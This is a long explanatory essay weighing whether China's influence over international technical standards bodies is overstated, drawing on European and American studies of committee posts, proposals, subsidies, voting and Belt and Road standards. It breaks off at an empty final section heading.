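# Is China's influence over international technical standards overstated? The European and academic assessments

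## How international standards are made, and the claim that China is taking them over

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product or process should work. Most standards exist so that things from different makers fit together. Countries never agreed on a single shape for power outlets, so manufacturers make the same charger in several versions and travellers carry adapters. Shipping containers do follow a common standard, so the same box can be stacked on ships all over the world. Both examples come from *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington.

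Standards can be worth a lot of money because many of them contain patented technology. A patent is standard-essential when following the standard requires using it, and its owner can then collect royalties from every company that builds to the standard. The owner also gets a head start because its products already fit. Graham Webster of Stanford University's DigiChina project pointed out in an early 2022 exchange in the online magazine ChinaFile that Qualcomm, the American chip company, has benefited in this way. He added that standards also matter politically, because some determine how devices gather and label information and so make it easier or harder for a state to watch people.

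Most standards carry no such stakes. In DigiChina's written forum *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* (2021), Patrick Lozada of the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade body, gave the example of an ISO committee that writes requirements for milking machines. The dispute about China mostly concerns a few fields, above all telecommunications and artificial intelligence.

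### From proposal to published standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the two large general standards bodies. Their members are national standards organisations, one for each country. Some are government agencies, but others, such as the American National Standards Institute, are not. SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards, belongs to ISO and IEC jointly. In May 2026 Rossi announced on ISO's behalf, in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, that one rulebook would apply to both bodies from 5 October. ISO/IEC (2026) describe it as the first common set of procedures in their history. Under this rulebook, a standard normally goes through six steps.

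1. A national body, or another authorised proposer such as the committee's secretariat, submits a proposal, if possible with a first draft, and nominates a project leader. The committee's participating members (the national bodies that have signed up for active work) vote on it, normally within 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts for the project.
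2. A working group drafts the text. National bodies appoint its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and not as national delegates. They carry on until they reach consensus on a draft.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, usually over eight weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. New drafts follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus. The chair can skip this step if the experts already agree.
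4. All national bodies vote on the resulting draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. That quarter, as ISO's own guide to voting points out, includes the votes of countries that took no part in the drafting.
5. If the text still needs technical changes, a revised version usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds.
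6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard, normally only after every known holder of a patent that it requires has offered to license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Nobody has to use the standard unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

All this often takes between eighteen months and three years, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, and sometimes longer.

ISO/IEC rules define consensus as general agreement in which no important group of interested parties keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. It does not require unanimity, and a group that goes on objecting has no veto. The committee's leadership alone decides whether consensus exists. That gives real discretion to the chair, who has no vote, and some to the secretariat, the national body that administers the committee, circulates its drafts and nominates its chair. Both must set aside any national position. They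 may not always do so, which is why so much of the argument about China concerns who holds these posts.

The voting rules leave China less room for influence. If a committee has 40 participating national bodies, all of them vote for or against a draft and nobody outside the committee votes, 11 votes against will defeat it. Its backers therefore need 30 votes in favour, and China has one vote like everyone else. Because abstentions do not count, a Chinese proposal needs support from other national bodies, or at least few that care enough to object.

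Two other bodies matter to the argument, and neither works quite like ISO. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, 193 of them according to de La Bruyère, Strub and Marek in *China's Digital Ambitions* (2022), a report for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute. Companies can also join, but Sheehan and Feldgoise report that participants frequently complain that the ITU's procedures allow geopolitics to drive decisions. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, is much closer to industry. Its partners are seven regional and national telecommunications organisations, one of them Chinese, and the engineers who submit and debate proposals mostly work for companies.

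### China's domestic system

The state plays a larger role in standardisation in China than in Europe or the United States. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, coordinates the work at home and represents the country in ISO. Until recently, government bodies controlled most standard-setting. A revised Standardization Law, in force since 1 January 2018, added a tier of market-led standards. Article 18 encourages industry associations, chambers of commerce and technology alliances to write their own standards for voluntary use, under the supervision of SAC and the ministries (*Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, English text from AppInChina, 2017). These "association standards" now exist alongside the national, sectoral and local standards that government bodies issue. Only some of the national standards are mandatory.

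It is unclear how much the new arrangement changed. SESEC, a project that the European Commission and the European standards organisations fund to follow Chinese standardisation, calls it a "dual supply" of government and market standards. But SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* notes that Chinese officials still write the procedural rules that European standards bodies often write for themselves, and concludes that the government keeps the leading role.

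Much of the alarm abroad centred on China Standards 2035, a research project that SAC launched in 2018 to prepare recommendations for a national strategy. Many people took it for an industrial plan like Made in China 2025, which its name echoes and which had already been badly received in Washington. The recommendations leaned towards a stronger role for industry inside a system that the state would still guide. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) write in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that other ministries and local standards bureaus saw the proposals as a threat to their own standard-setting powers and resisted fiercely. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that the government never fully adopted the recommendations.

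In 2020, before the plan came out, Naomi Wilson warned against taking its title at face value. Wilson was then a policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, Wilson likened Made in China 2025 to a motivational speech before a game, mainly for a Chinese audience, and expected the new plan to be similar. Wilson argued that the Chinese government and its American critics both mistook international standards for rules that the winner imposes, when companies pick whichever standards suit their products.

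In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the official strategy, the National Standardization Development Outline. According to the translation in SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), it set two targets for 2025: market standards would carry equal weight with government ones, and China would have adopted more than 85 per cent of international standards as domestic ones. It put artificial intelligence, quantum information and biotechnology first among the fields for standards research. It also promised more cooperation with countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad, and support for international standards organisations that settle in China. Provinces were to include standardisation in their performance evaluations, and everyone was to uphold "the party's overall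 leadership over standardization".

This document can be read as supporting almost any view of China. Taken literally, the 85 per cent target would have China adopt international standards, the opposite of a takeover. Sheehan and colleagues still expected other countries to be suspicious of it, because domestic and international standards would also match if China pushed its own standards onto everyone else. They gave the number little weight because officials can easily manipulate what counts as alignment. Translations also differ on how large a role the state keeps. SESEC's version of the goal for 2035 describes a "government-led" system, while *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), translated for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "government-guided".

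### The takeover claim

Sheehan and Feldgoise describe a "master narrative" that took hold in Washington from about 2019, and which they think is wrong. According to this narrative, China is taking over international standards bodies and manipulating standards in order to dominate technology worldwide. The Los Angeles Times published a short popular version in June 2020, the opinion article *How the West could win a technological 'shadow war' with China*. It argued that China pushes for chairmanships, that chairmanships let Beijing set the agenda, and that those who set the standards get more royalties, better prices and a larger share of the market.

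Daniel Russel and Blake Berger of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, made a more detailed case in *Stacking the Deck* (2021). They wrote that Beijing has "significantly enhanced its ability" to get its own proposals approved and to resist those it dislikes. They say China lobbies for key posts in the standards bodies and also promotes its standards along with the telecommunications networks and other systems it exports through the Digital Silk Road, the technological arm of the Belt and Road. In ChinaFile, they added that party leaders speak abroad of mutual benefit but at home present standard-setting as a zero-sum contest between nations.

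Emily de La Bruyère, co-founder of the consulting firm Horizon Advisory, went further in the chapter on standards in the NBR report, judging China's influence "far greater than most analysts recognize". She argued that standards are hard to dislodge once an industry has built on them, so whoever sets them early keeps the advantage, and that digital technology is new enough for a latecomer to do so. China is large enough to have a significant voice in the committees, and its government can get companies, universities and officials to work toward the same goals. Its factories can make a specification common before any committee approves it, and foreign firms comply with Chinese national standards to sell there. She thought no rival was likely to match this combination, and that most governments were not competing at all.

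This was partly a reply to the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021), which drew on expert interviews and data on the membership of standards bodies. It found that Beijing was seeking more influence, but that there was "no cause for concern" about unfair Chinese influence, at least for the time being. De La Bruyère conceded that China's presence in ISO was not out of proportion to its market, and that its influence over the whole international system was still limited. But de La Bruyère thought the Atlantic Council had missed how fast China's presence was growing, how well a centralised state could use it, and how strong China already was in telecommunications.

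So the best version of the claim is largely a forecast, and much of the evidence for it is what Chinese officials and academics have written about their own ambitions. Wilson's objection applies here, because a government trying to inspire its own companies is an unreliable source on its own power. Still, ambition backed by money sometimes succeeds. For China to gain control, state backing has to produce committee seats and proposals, these have to lead to adopted standards, and other countries and companies have to be unable to avoid those standards. If any of these steps fails, China has a large presence in the committees but little control over other countries and companies.

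### The authors who examined it

The researchers and industry experts who looked into the claim between 2020 and 2023 do not form a school. Some call it plainly exaggerated, while John Seaman and Tim Rühlig deny that China dominates but worry about its growing power. These worked at European institutions:

- John Seaman, of the French Institute of International Relations in Paris, published a study in 2020 and joined the ChinaFile exchange in 2022.
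- Tim Rühlig, of the German Council on Foreign Relations, published a report in December 2021 and contributed to both DigiChina and ChinaFile.
- Julia Voo and Rogier Creemers wrote a 2021 study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands.

Justus Baron of Northwestern University, near Chicago, and Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University worked across the Atlantic on a 2021 study of who attends and leads standards meetings. The rest wrote from American institutions:

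- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contributed to DigiChina in 2021 and ChinaFile in 2022.
- Patrick Lozada, of the Telecommunications Industry Association, contributed to the same two exchanges.
- Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief at Stanford, convened the 2021 forum and wrote for ChinaFile in 2022.
- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist then at Stanford, wrote for ChinaFile in 2022.
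- Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise published their Carnegie analysis in February 2023.

Lozada, like Wilson, spoke for an industry association. Companies that sell the same equipment everywhere would lose out if standards split into rival Chinese and Western sets, so both had a commercial reason to play down the danger, though they were also closer than most academics to the people who sit in the meetings. Stanford's DigiChina project stated that the answers in its forum did not represent the project's views, so it would be wrong to quote Toner, Lozada or Rühlig as a Stanford finding.

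## What Seaman and Rühlig say about the sources of China's influence

John Seaman and Tim Rühlig have written at length about where China's influence comes from, and both sides of the argument over whether it is overstated can quote them. Seaman (2020), in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization*, found that China "by no means dominates" the international standards bodies but is "rapidly emerging as a formidable power" in standards development. These findings are compatible, because the first describes China's position at the time and the second describes how fast it was changing.

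### Seaman's two tracks

In 2018 and 2019, when alarm in Washington was only beginning, Seaman drew on documents, workshops and interviews with experts from research institutes, companies and standards bodies in China and Europe. He concluded that China was following a "dual track".

On one track, Chinese officials and companies work inside the established bodies. The telecommunications companies took this approach after China backed its own mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, which never became a viable competitor. They concluded that it made more sense to influence a shared standard from within 3GPP. Seaman found progress on this track slow. China was gaining committee posts but had trouble finding qualified people to chair the committees, and many of its proposals failed.

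China also works outside the established standards bodies, by signing agreements with individual governments on the "mutual recognition" of standards and by including standards in its Belt and Road plans. Seaman suspected that slow progress in the established bodies was one reason for this. China seeks technical cooperation from France or Germany in fields such as electric vehicles, and some companies worried that their Chinese counterparts saw this as a way to acquire technology. It is in a better position to export its own standards to Vietnam, Myanmar or Indonesia. Chinese experts told Seaman that poorer countries want Chinese standards because Western ones cost too much.

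If China works mainly through ISO and 3GPP, it gets a larger say in a system that everyone shares. If it works mainly through bilateral deals, the world may split into zones with incompatible standards, even if China wins no committee votes. Seaman worried more about this fragmentation than about a takeover. He thought the outcome depended partly on whether China believed it could shape the existing bodies, and partly on whether the United States and Europe would accommodate some of China's interests.

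According to Seaman, China's influence rests mainly on its technology, because a country needs advanced technology to write standards that others want, and money is a poor substitute. Applications to write association standards in China rose sharply after the 2018 reform, partly because applicants received financial rewards just for filing. Seaman thought the result was more quantity than quality.

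### Rühlig's account of standardisation power

Rühlig (2021), in *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards*, offered a more systematic model in a brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. He started with what a country gains from shaping standards, and distinguished four dimensions of power:

- Economic power comes from royalties on standard-essential patents and from the costs that competitors bear when they have to redesign their products. Rühlig (2023), in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, his written testimony to a US congressional commission, gives the example of Qualcomm, which earned €5.2 billion from licences in 2017, more than a fifth of its revenue. (The 2021 brief gives the same figure for Ericsson, apparently by mistake.)
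- Legal power comes from world trade rules. A country whose standards differ from the international ones may have to justify the difference, for example on health grounds.
- Political power comes from lock-in, and perhaps from security. Some experts think that whoever develops a technology knows its weaknesses best. Others answer that standard-setting is so open that rival engineers would find the flaws. Rühlig leaves this dispute open.
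- Discursive power is the ability to shape what people regard as normal technology, including how much privacy they expect from it. It also covers the prestige of a country whose solutions others accept.

Only the economic dimension is at all easy to count. Rühlig reported in 2021 that Chinese companies held about one-third of the patents declared essential to 5G, against about 7 per cent for 4G. The increase is large, but the figures are historical, and Rühlig told the commission in 2023 that patent counts were not the best way to calculate influence on standards. He added that IPlytics, a patent database, rated the Chinese 5G patents as the least important among those from the leading 5G countries, based on proxies for technological relevance. China therefore moved from the margins of mobile technology to the largest share of declared patents, but this does not show that it contributed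 a third of 5G's value.

Rühlig then asked what enables a country to shape standards, and sorted the answers into technical, material and reputational factors.

The technical factors are expertise, early use of a technology and regular work in the committees. The Chinese state supports all three. For 5G, it sponsored what Rühlig describes as the world's largest trial area, in the Yangtze River Delta, and told the state-controlled mobile operators to install the most advanced version. Operators in Europe and America mostly chose a cheaper upgrade of their 4G networks. Early use gives companies evidence that their solutions work in practice, and in China the state carried much of the financial risk.

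The material factors are money and size. Chinese companies receive subsidies, cheap loans and preferential public contracts, and they can experiment in an enormous home market. Local governments also pay for standards directly. In March 2022 Chaoyang, a district of Beijing, offered up to 30,000 yuan for contributions to international standards, and elsewhere in China such support can reach 1 million yuan. Western companies get little or no such support. The payments give companies a reason to split one contribution into several, although caps on the subsidies limit this.

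Reputation depends partly on unity, since a proposal carries more weight when a whole national industry backs it. In 2013 the Chinese government set up a 5G promotion group in which ministries, research institutes and companies coordinated their positions, and it later created a similar group for 6G. But Rühlig warned that outsiders often overestimate how united China is. That warning is relevant to Clingendael's *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), a more alarmed Dutch report that describes companies, state institutions and diplomats as pursuing one shared objective.

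Rühlig (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, a study for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, judged that China's strategies were "not radically different" from Western ones, but that China stood out for the systematic support of its authorities. *Practice diffusion*, a journal article on China as a latecomer to standard-setting, similarly treats mastery of existing practices as a key part of China's growing influence in the established standards bodies.

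The model's weakness is that it doesn't show how much each source contributes to China's influence. Rühlig calls technical expertise necessary but not sufficient, which leaves open how much influence China would lose if the subsidies stopped. If it would lose little, China is mostly doing what Germany and the United States did before it, but the complaint about unfair competition is much stronger if it would lose most of its influence.

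Rühlig's four scenarios for the future differ in whether countries mainly cooperate or compete over standards and whether they keep one set of institutions.

| | One set of institutions | Separate institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | The existing bodies adapt to China | Two systems coexist in harmony |
| **Competition** | The existing bodies stop working properly | Rival bodies compete |

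He did not expect the existing bodies to survive for long while dysfunctional. He also did not expect two systems to coexist in harmony, because each would want its standards to apply worldwide. The remaining possibilities were gradual adaptation, which he preferred, and open rivalry, and he thought different industries might go different ways.

The evidence since then is mixed. The researchers behind China Standards 2035 had proposed a Belt and Road standards forum that could have become a rival to ISO, but the government left it out of its 2021 strategy. But in September 2022, a new alliance for wireless networking standards started work in Shenzhen. Rühlig described it as the first of the China-based consortia promised in the strategy, though he could cite only rumours of the others.

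### Railways and lock-in

Rühlig returned several times to railways, his main example of political power. If a country builds a line to Chinese standards for signalling, voltage and traction equipment, products built elsewhere to other specifications do not fit. Only Chinese companies can then maintain or extend the line, and replacing everything would cost too much.

So far the dependence is commercial, much like that of a company that runs on Microsoft Windows. It becomes political because the country cannot do without its railway and the Chinese state owns the railway companies. Beijing could demand concessions in return for maintenance. It might not have to, since a government in this position would hesitate to oppose China on an issue important to Beijing.

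China can spread its technical standards abroad without approval from an international standards body. According to Rühlig, it offers "package deals" in which it lends money for a railway on condition that a Chinese company builds it to Chinese standards. His examples are the Jakarta–Bandung line in Indonesia, the Abuja–Kaduna line in Nigeria, and the lines from Ethiopia to Djibouti and from China to Laos.

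The commercial half of the argument is better supported than the political half. Rühlig's examples show Chinese standards spreading abroad along with Chinese loans. He does not present them as cases where Beijing threatened to withhold maintenance, or where a government changed its policy because it feared Beijing would.

The commercial dependence may also vary. China's main lines have the same track gauge as most of Europe's, and Rühlig told the commission that for a long time China mostly adopted European railway standards before developing different ones. The strength of the lock-in therefore depends on which components differ and how much it costs to adapt them. But Rühlig says Chinese standards are often harder to adapt than European ones, which would make switching away from them more expensive.

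Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for documented cases of Chinese companies using standards to lock in Belt and Road countries, and found few beyond a handful of railways. They added that the problem could be widespread but unpublicised. Rühlig's testimony mentions that Turkmenistan registered 83 Chinese standards, which reportedly saved a Chinese oil company 15 per cent of its investment in a gas project. That saving does not show whether Turkmenistan could still switch to another supplier.

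The evidence is incomplete partly because nobody keeps a register of standards that spread through use instead of committee approval. Seaman reports the analyst Laure Deron's view that someone would have to go through the agreements and project terms to find out whether China requires its standards by contract or Chinese companies simply bring them along when they do the work.

### What the bilateral agreements are worth

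China's many bilateral agreements are easier to count. Seaman's study cites an official total of 85 agreements with 49 countries and regions. By September 2019, according to Rühlig, there were 90 with 52. Ifri's *Technical Standards, Soft Connectivity and China's Belt and Road*, the summary of a paper Seaman published in February 2025, puts the total at 108 with 65 partners, now including institutions as well as countries and regions. That is only 18 more agreements than in September 2019, more than five years earlier.

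Most of the agreements seem to do very little. Rühlig reported in 2021 that Chinese experts considered them vague and mostly "no more than paper tigers". Sheehan and Feldgoise cite Chinese experts who said the agreements had "no substance". These admissions carry some weight, because Chinese standards experts have more reason to exaggerate the agreements' importance than to play it down.

Seaman became more doubtful about the Belt and Road over time. In his 2020 study he called it "a formidable platform for standards diffusion". That summer, in the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine, he noted "much doubt" about the practical use of the agreements. But he was more concerned about the policy behind them, because two official action plans had extended standards work to fields such as e-commerce and healthcare. By 2025 he thought the Belt and Road had "little value as a platform for cooperation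 in and of itself" and described its standards work as a patchwork of separate deals.

He still believed that Chinese standards spread abroad through actual investments. But the companies that take these standards abroad also want their products to work with those of foreign partners and competitors, which gives them a reason to resist fragmentation.

In *BRI moves from concrete and cargo to standard setting*, an opinion article in the state-run China Daily, Cai and Gan (2026) say that the emphasis of the Belt and Road is moving from railways and ports to rules. This is again evidence only of ambition. Showing that the ambition is succeeding would require new cases of countries that cannot switch away from Chinese standards.

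### Two figures for China's use of international standards

If China valued international standards bodies only as a way to project power, it would have less reason to adopt their standards at home. Seaman puts China's adoption of international standards at about 50 per cent and Rühlig puts it at 21 per cent, but the two figures appear to measure different things.

Seaman estimates the share of international standards that China has adopted. The official figure was 79 per cent, but his interviewees explained that China slightly modifies many ISO standards before issuing them as national ones, and he put the effective rate at roughly half. The rate for consumer goods was 95 per cent.

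Rühlig reports what share of the new standards China issued each year came from international bodies. That share fell from as much as 70 per cent in the late 1990s to 54 per cent in 2005 and 21 per cent in 2017.

Both rates can be right. In a hypothetical case where there are 1,000 international standards and China has adopted 500 of them, Seaman's rate is 50 per cent. If China then issues 100 new standards in a year and takes 21 of them from international bodies, Rühlig's rate is 21 per cent. Rühlig's rate can also fall without China adopting fewer international standards. For a country that adopts 70 of them every year, the rate is 70 per cent if it issues 100 standards a year and 21 per cent if it issues 333.

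The government's 85 per cent target, set in the 2021 outline, uses a measure similar to Seaman's. The target looks modest against the official figure of 79 per cent but very ambitious against his estimate of 50 per cent. Sheehan and Feldgoise call it unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Rühlig also thinks it is far from reality, but he supports this with the 21 per cent figure, which is not directly comparable.

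In 2021 Rühlig took the decline as a sign that China's real motive in the international bodies was a "craving for power". In 2023 he still thought this possible but added a more mundane explanation. The Standardization Administration tries to limit the number of national standards, and Chinese standards experts would rather fill the available places with their own, since writing a standard creates more work and secures more jobs than adopting one. If so, the 85 per cent target could be Beijing's way of overcoming resistance among its own experts.

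He also reported that, according to the European Chamber, the adoption of international standards had recovered slightly since 2017, although the longer-term trend was downward. The adoption figures are therefore weak evidence about China's motives.

### How far the word "sceptic" fits

Rühlig has always had some concern about China's influence on international standard-setting, though he has never said that China dominates it. His first long paper on the subject, *Technical Standardisation* (2020), published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, was fairly hopeful, suggesting that China's domestic reforms might give Europe a chance to influence the Chinese approach.

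*The Shape of Things to Come* (December 2021) says that China is "not yet dominating". In his DigiChina answer that month, Rühlig called China's growing influence natural and wrote that only "a tiny share" of Chinese standards reflected authoritarian values, though he thought these few could have large effects if they became international. In *The Rise of Tech Standards Foreign Policy* (2022), a commentary for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), he judged that China "still lags behind the EU and the US".

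The following month he told ChinaFile that growing Chinese power over standards "should concern us", because China is neither a democracy nor a security ally nor a free market economy. In *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), Rühlig tied Europe's technological sovereignty to its ability to set global standards. But he told Congress that June that China's growing footprint was not in itself a threat, and that its influence was not negative as long as China was integrating into the existing bodies. He called the spread of Chinese standards through the Belt and Road "by far the most concerning development".

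These statements are more consistent than they first appear. Rühlig doubts that China dominates standard-setting, but he takes its power seriously. He thinks it is legitimate for Chinese engineers to gain influence through good technology, but worries about what the party-state might do with that influence, especially where it can bypass the committees.

Rühlig's more recent work covers a wider range of subjects. Agence Europe's *EU has means to put pressure on Beijing, according to EUISS* describes a March 2026 report that he wrote with Alicia Garcia-Herrero for the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy think tank. The report looks for weaknesses in China that Europe could exploit, and proposes that Europe preserve and create "technological chokepoints".

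The label suits Seaman somewhat better, especially since 2025, because he came to doubt the Belt and Road as well as the idea of Chinese dominance. Even so, he told ChinaFile in 2022 that a broader fragmentation of standards was becoming "a distinct possibility". In *China, technical standardization, and the future of globalization* (2024), he credits China with "grand ambitions" and with having laid the groundwork for an ecosystem centred on itself. He accepts that China could help to break up the international system, though he doubts that it is taking it over.

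## Whether seats, proposals and votes give China control of what is adopted

People who say that China dominates the standards bodies usually point to counts. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, noted that some of them cite the growing number of Chinese nationals and company representatives in leadership roles. Such counts measure how much China takes part, whereas control would mean that Chinese proposals regularly become standards even when other members object.

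### Posts at ISO, IEC and the ITU

Chinese nationals have held the most visible posts in the international standards bodies. In 2015 Zhang Xiaogang became the first Chinese president of ISO and Zhao Houlin took over the ITU. Shu Yinbiao, who chaired China's state-owned electricity grid company, became president of the IEC in 2020. Voo and Creemers, in LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021), wrote that Beijing had succeeded in placing Chinese nationals in positions of authority, including at the ITU, but they thought critics asserted the risks more often than they demonstrated them. These posts also change hands, and in September 2022 the ITU's members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as its next head. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, observed that the vote attracted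 unusual press attention for a UN technical agency.

Secretariats are more closely involved in drafting standards. In 2018 China held 10.3 per cent of ISO secretariats, according to figures that Seaman took from AFNOR, the French standards organisation. Germany held 18 per cent, the United States 14, and Britain, Japan and France about 10 each. At the IEC, China held no more than 5 per cent of either the secretariats or the chairs.

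Some of China's posts also gave it less influence than one might assume from the totals. By 2019 China had 79 ISO secretariats, but it shared 17 under a scheme that lets developing countries learn the work alongside an experienced member. More than a quarter of the ISO committees that China administered had a chair from another country.

Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* cites combined totals for ISO and the IEC that cover a longer period.

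| Date | Body | Secretariats held by China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ISO | 10.3 per cent of the total | Seaman |
| 2019 | ISO | 79, including 17 shared | Seaman |
| 2019 | ISO and IEC | 88 | Baron and Kanevskaia |
| End of 2020 | ISO and IEC | 75 | Baron and Kanevskaia |
| 2021 | ISO | 69 (sixth place) | Sheehan and Feldgoise |

The two figures for 2019 nearly agree once Seaman's 10 IEC secretariats are included. The numbers then fell. Part of the drop may come from different ways of counting shared posts, but Sheehan and Feldgoise also put the 2021 total slightly below the 2016 total. So China gained many secretariats over the 2010s, but the growth stopped at about the time Washington became alarmed.

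China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when it ranked third behind Britain and Germany.

### Who chairs the meetings at 3GPP and the IETF

The best data on telecommunications and the internet come from Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021). They collected 310,685 attendance records and almost 18,000 records of who chaired a meeting. The records run from 1999 to early 2019 for 3GPP and from 1994 to 2019 for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that writes the internet's core protocols. Baron and Kanevskaia used phone numbers, countries given at registration and patent records to work out where the 43,209 participants lived.

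Between 2014 and 2017, people living in China made up 19 per cent of attendees at 3GPP meetings but only 8 per cent of chairs. At the IETF, the shares were 9 and 4 per cent. The groups overrepresented among chairs were Europeans at 3GPP (34 per cent of attendees and 59 per cent of chairs) and North Americans at the IETF (38 and 61 per cent).

Baron and Kanevskaia examined whether engineers become chairs because of their personal attributes or their employer. For each new appointment to an existing group, they compared the person chosen with everyone who had attended in the previous year. They also followed engineers who changed employers, including those whose company was bought by another, because an acquisition changes an engineer's employer for reasons probably unrelated to the engineer's chances of becoming a chair.

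Experience and technical record mattered most in the choice of leaders at both the IETF and 3GPP. The average 3GPP chair had been to about 113 earlier 3GPP meetings, compared with 57 for the average attendee. Working for one of the biggest companies also helped at the IETF, but not consistently at 3GPP. This was surprising because people attend 3GPP explicitly as company representatives, while anyone can join the IETF. One possible reason is that 3GPP has rules to balance interests in its leadership. For example, a group's chair and vice-chair may not come from the same region or company unless nobody else is available.

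This means neither Beijing nor Huawei can fill these posts at will. The study does not show that chairs are impartial once in post, a question Baron and Kanevskaia leave to further research. Their research centre has received money from Qualcomm and Intel, but that gives them no obvious reason to play down Huawei's influence.

In the most recent years of Baron and Kanevskaia's data, Huawei sent more people than any other company to 3GPP, the IETF and the group that writes the Wi-Fi standards. No company had led in all three before. Huawei had also hired far more people with previous experience in standards bodies than any of its competitors. Baron and Kanevskaia called fears of a Chinese takeover of the leadership "still premature", but they expected Huawei to gain more chairs because experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair.

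According to SESEC, Chinese organisations held 17 per cent of the chairs and vice-chairs at 3GPP in 2012, 19 per cent in 2017 and 36 per cent in October 2021. By then they had 20 posts, ahead of the United States with 12 and South Korea with 7, although Samsung held the most of any company.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 8 per cent above, because SESEC counts the organisations that hold the posts, while Baron and Kanevskaia count people by where they live. An engineer in Sweden who works for Huawei would count as Chinese in SESEC's data and European in Baron and Kanevskaia's. But SESEC's series nearly doubles in four years, so the finding that Chinese chairs lag behind Chinese attendance, which was true up to about 2017, should no longer be used to describe 3GPP.

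### Proposals that earn a subsidy

Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study that the US Congress ordered through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that China led the ITU's standards arm by a wide margin in both leadership posts and proposals, but that no country held a similar position at ISO. Exovera is a subsidiary of an American defence contractor and had no evident reason to be lenient, yet it concluded that the quality and value of China's participation were still debated.

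One reason to doubt that seats and proposals give China control is that its subsidies for contributions to international standards reward quantity. Official documents also measure success largely by counts, such as the number of posts Chinese experts hold and the number of Chinese standards that become international ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Chinese participants are said to make dozens of low-quality proposals in the ITU's subcommittees, often just to collect the subsidies. Other members usually reject these quickly, but dealing with them takes time, and some American companies have stopped attending as a result.

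China's share of proposals rises when rivals leave, even if it has persuaded no one. Chinese involvement can still do harm. Helen Toner, in the DigiChina forum, expected most state-driven Chinese involvement to degrade the process and produce worse standards, without giving China a meaningful geopolitical advantage.

Not all the proposals are weak, though. By March 2019 China had proposed 11 standards for the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to a network) at ISO and the IEC. According to Seaman, five had been published and the other six were still under review. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that whoever writes an early draft often has an outsized effect on the final text, and that drafting takes a lot of expensive labour. A government that pays for this work gives its companies a head start without breaking any rule. This seems a more serious concern than the many weak proposals,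 because the subsidy buys influence over a text that other members may accept.

### Votes on instruction

The clearest reports of misconduct concern voting. According to Defense One (2021), a representative of Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, voted for a proposal from Qualcomm over one from Huawei, and people in China attacked the company as unpatriotic. Lenovo later switched its vote to Huawei, and its co-founder Liu Chuanzhi wrote that Chinese companies "should be united". Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had been told they had to vote for Huawei's proposal.

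Lenovo's first vote shows that Chinese companies do not automatically act together, and the reaction shows that they may come under pressure at home when they don't. Such pressure gains China no extra votes at ISO, where it has a single vote however many companies it sends. It could matter more at 3GPP, where companies vote separately. But contested elections for 3GPP chairs use a secret ballot, so a company could vote against Huawei without anyone at home finding out. A candidate also needs 71 per cent of the vote to win in the first round.

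The United States also has many votes. The Atlantic Council found that the country held at least half of the votes in 11 of the 39 standards bodies it examined. The Council published the study with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American technology companies.

The comments that NIST collected for the study Congress had ordered are the nearest thing to a survey of how common such pressure is. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021), in *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards*, read the submissions from 15 US private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations. Only one described a specific incident of undue Chinese influence. Two more said that Chinese participants were influencing procedures unfairly, but gave no example.

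This is useful evidence because many of these associations represent companies that compete with Chinese ones. It is also a small sample, and each association speaks for many companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that the commenters may have kept quiet about incidents because they feared retaliation in China or an excessive response from Washington. The commenters also had other aims. Twelve of the 15 asked the government to subsidise their participation, and ten wanted looser export controls so that they could work on standards with blacklisted Chinese companies.

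The commenters did complain about unequal competition. More than half believed that China's political system pushed its companies to take part more than the market alone would. By one estimate, a single engineer working on standards costs $300,000 a year, which is hard for a smaller American company to afford.

After the Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, many American companies stopped attending working groups in which Huawei took part, for fear of breaking the law. For a time, Huawei faced fewer American competitors in those groups. The department later allowed some exceptions, but most commenters thought them too narrow.

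### WAPI and New IP

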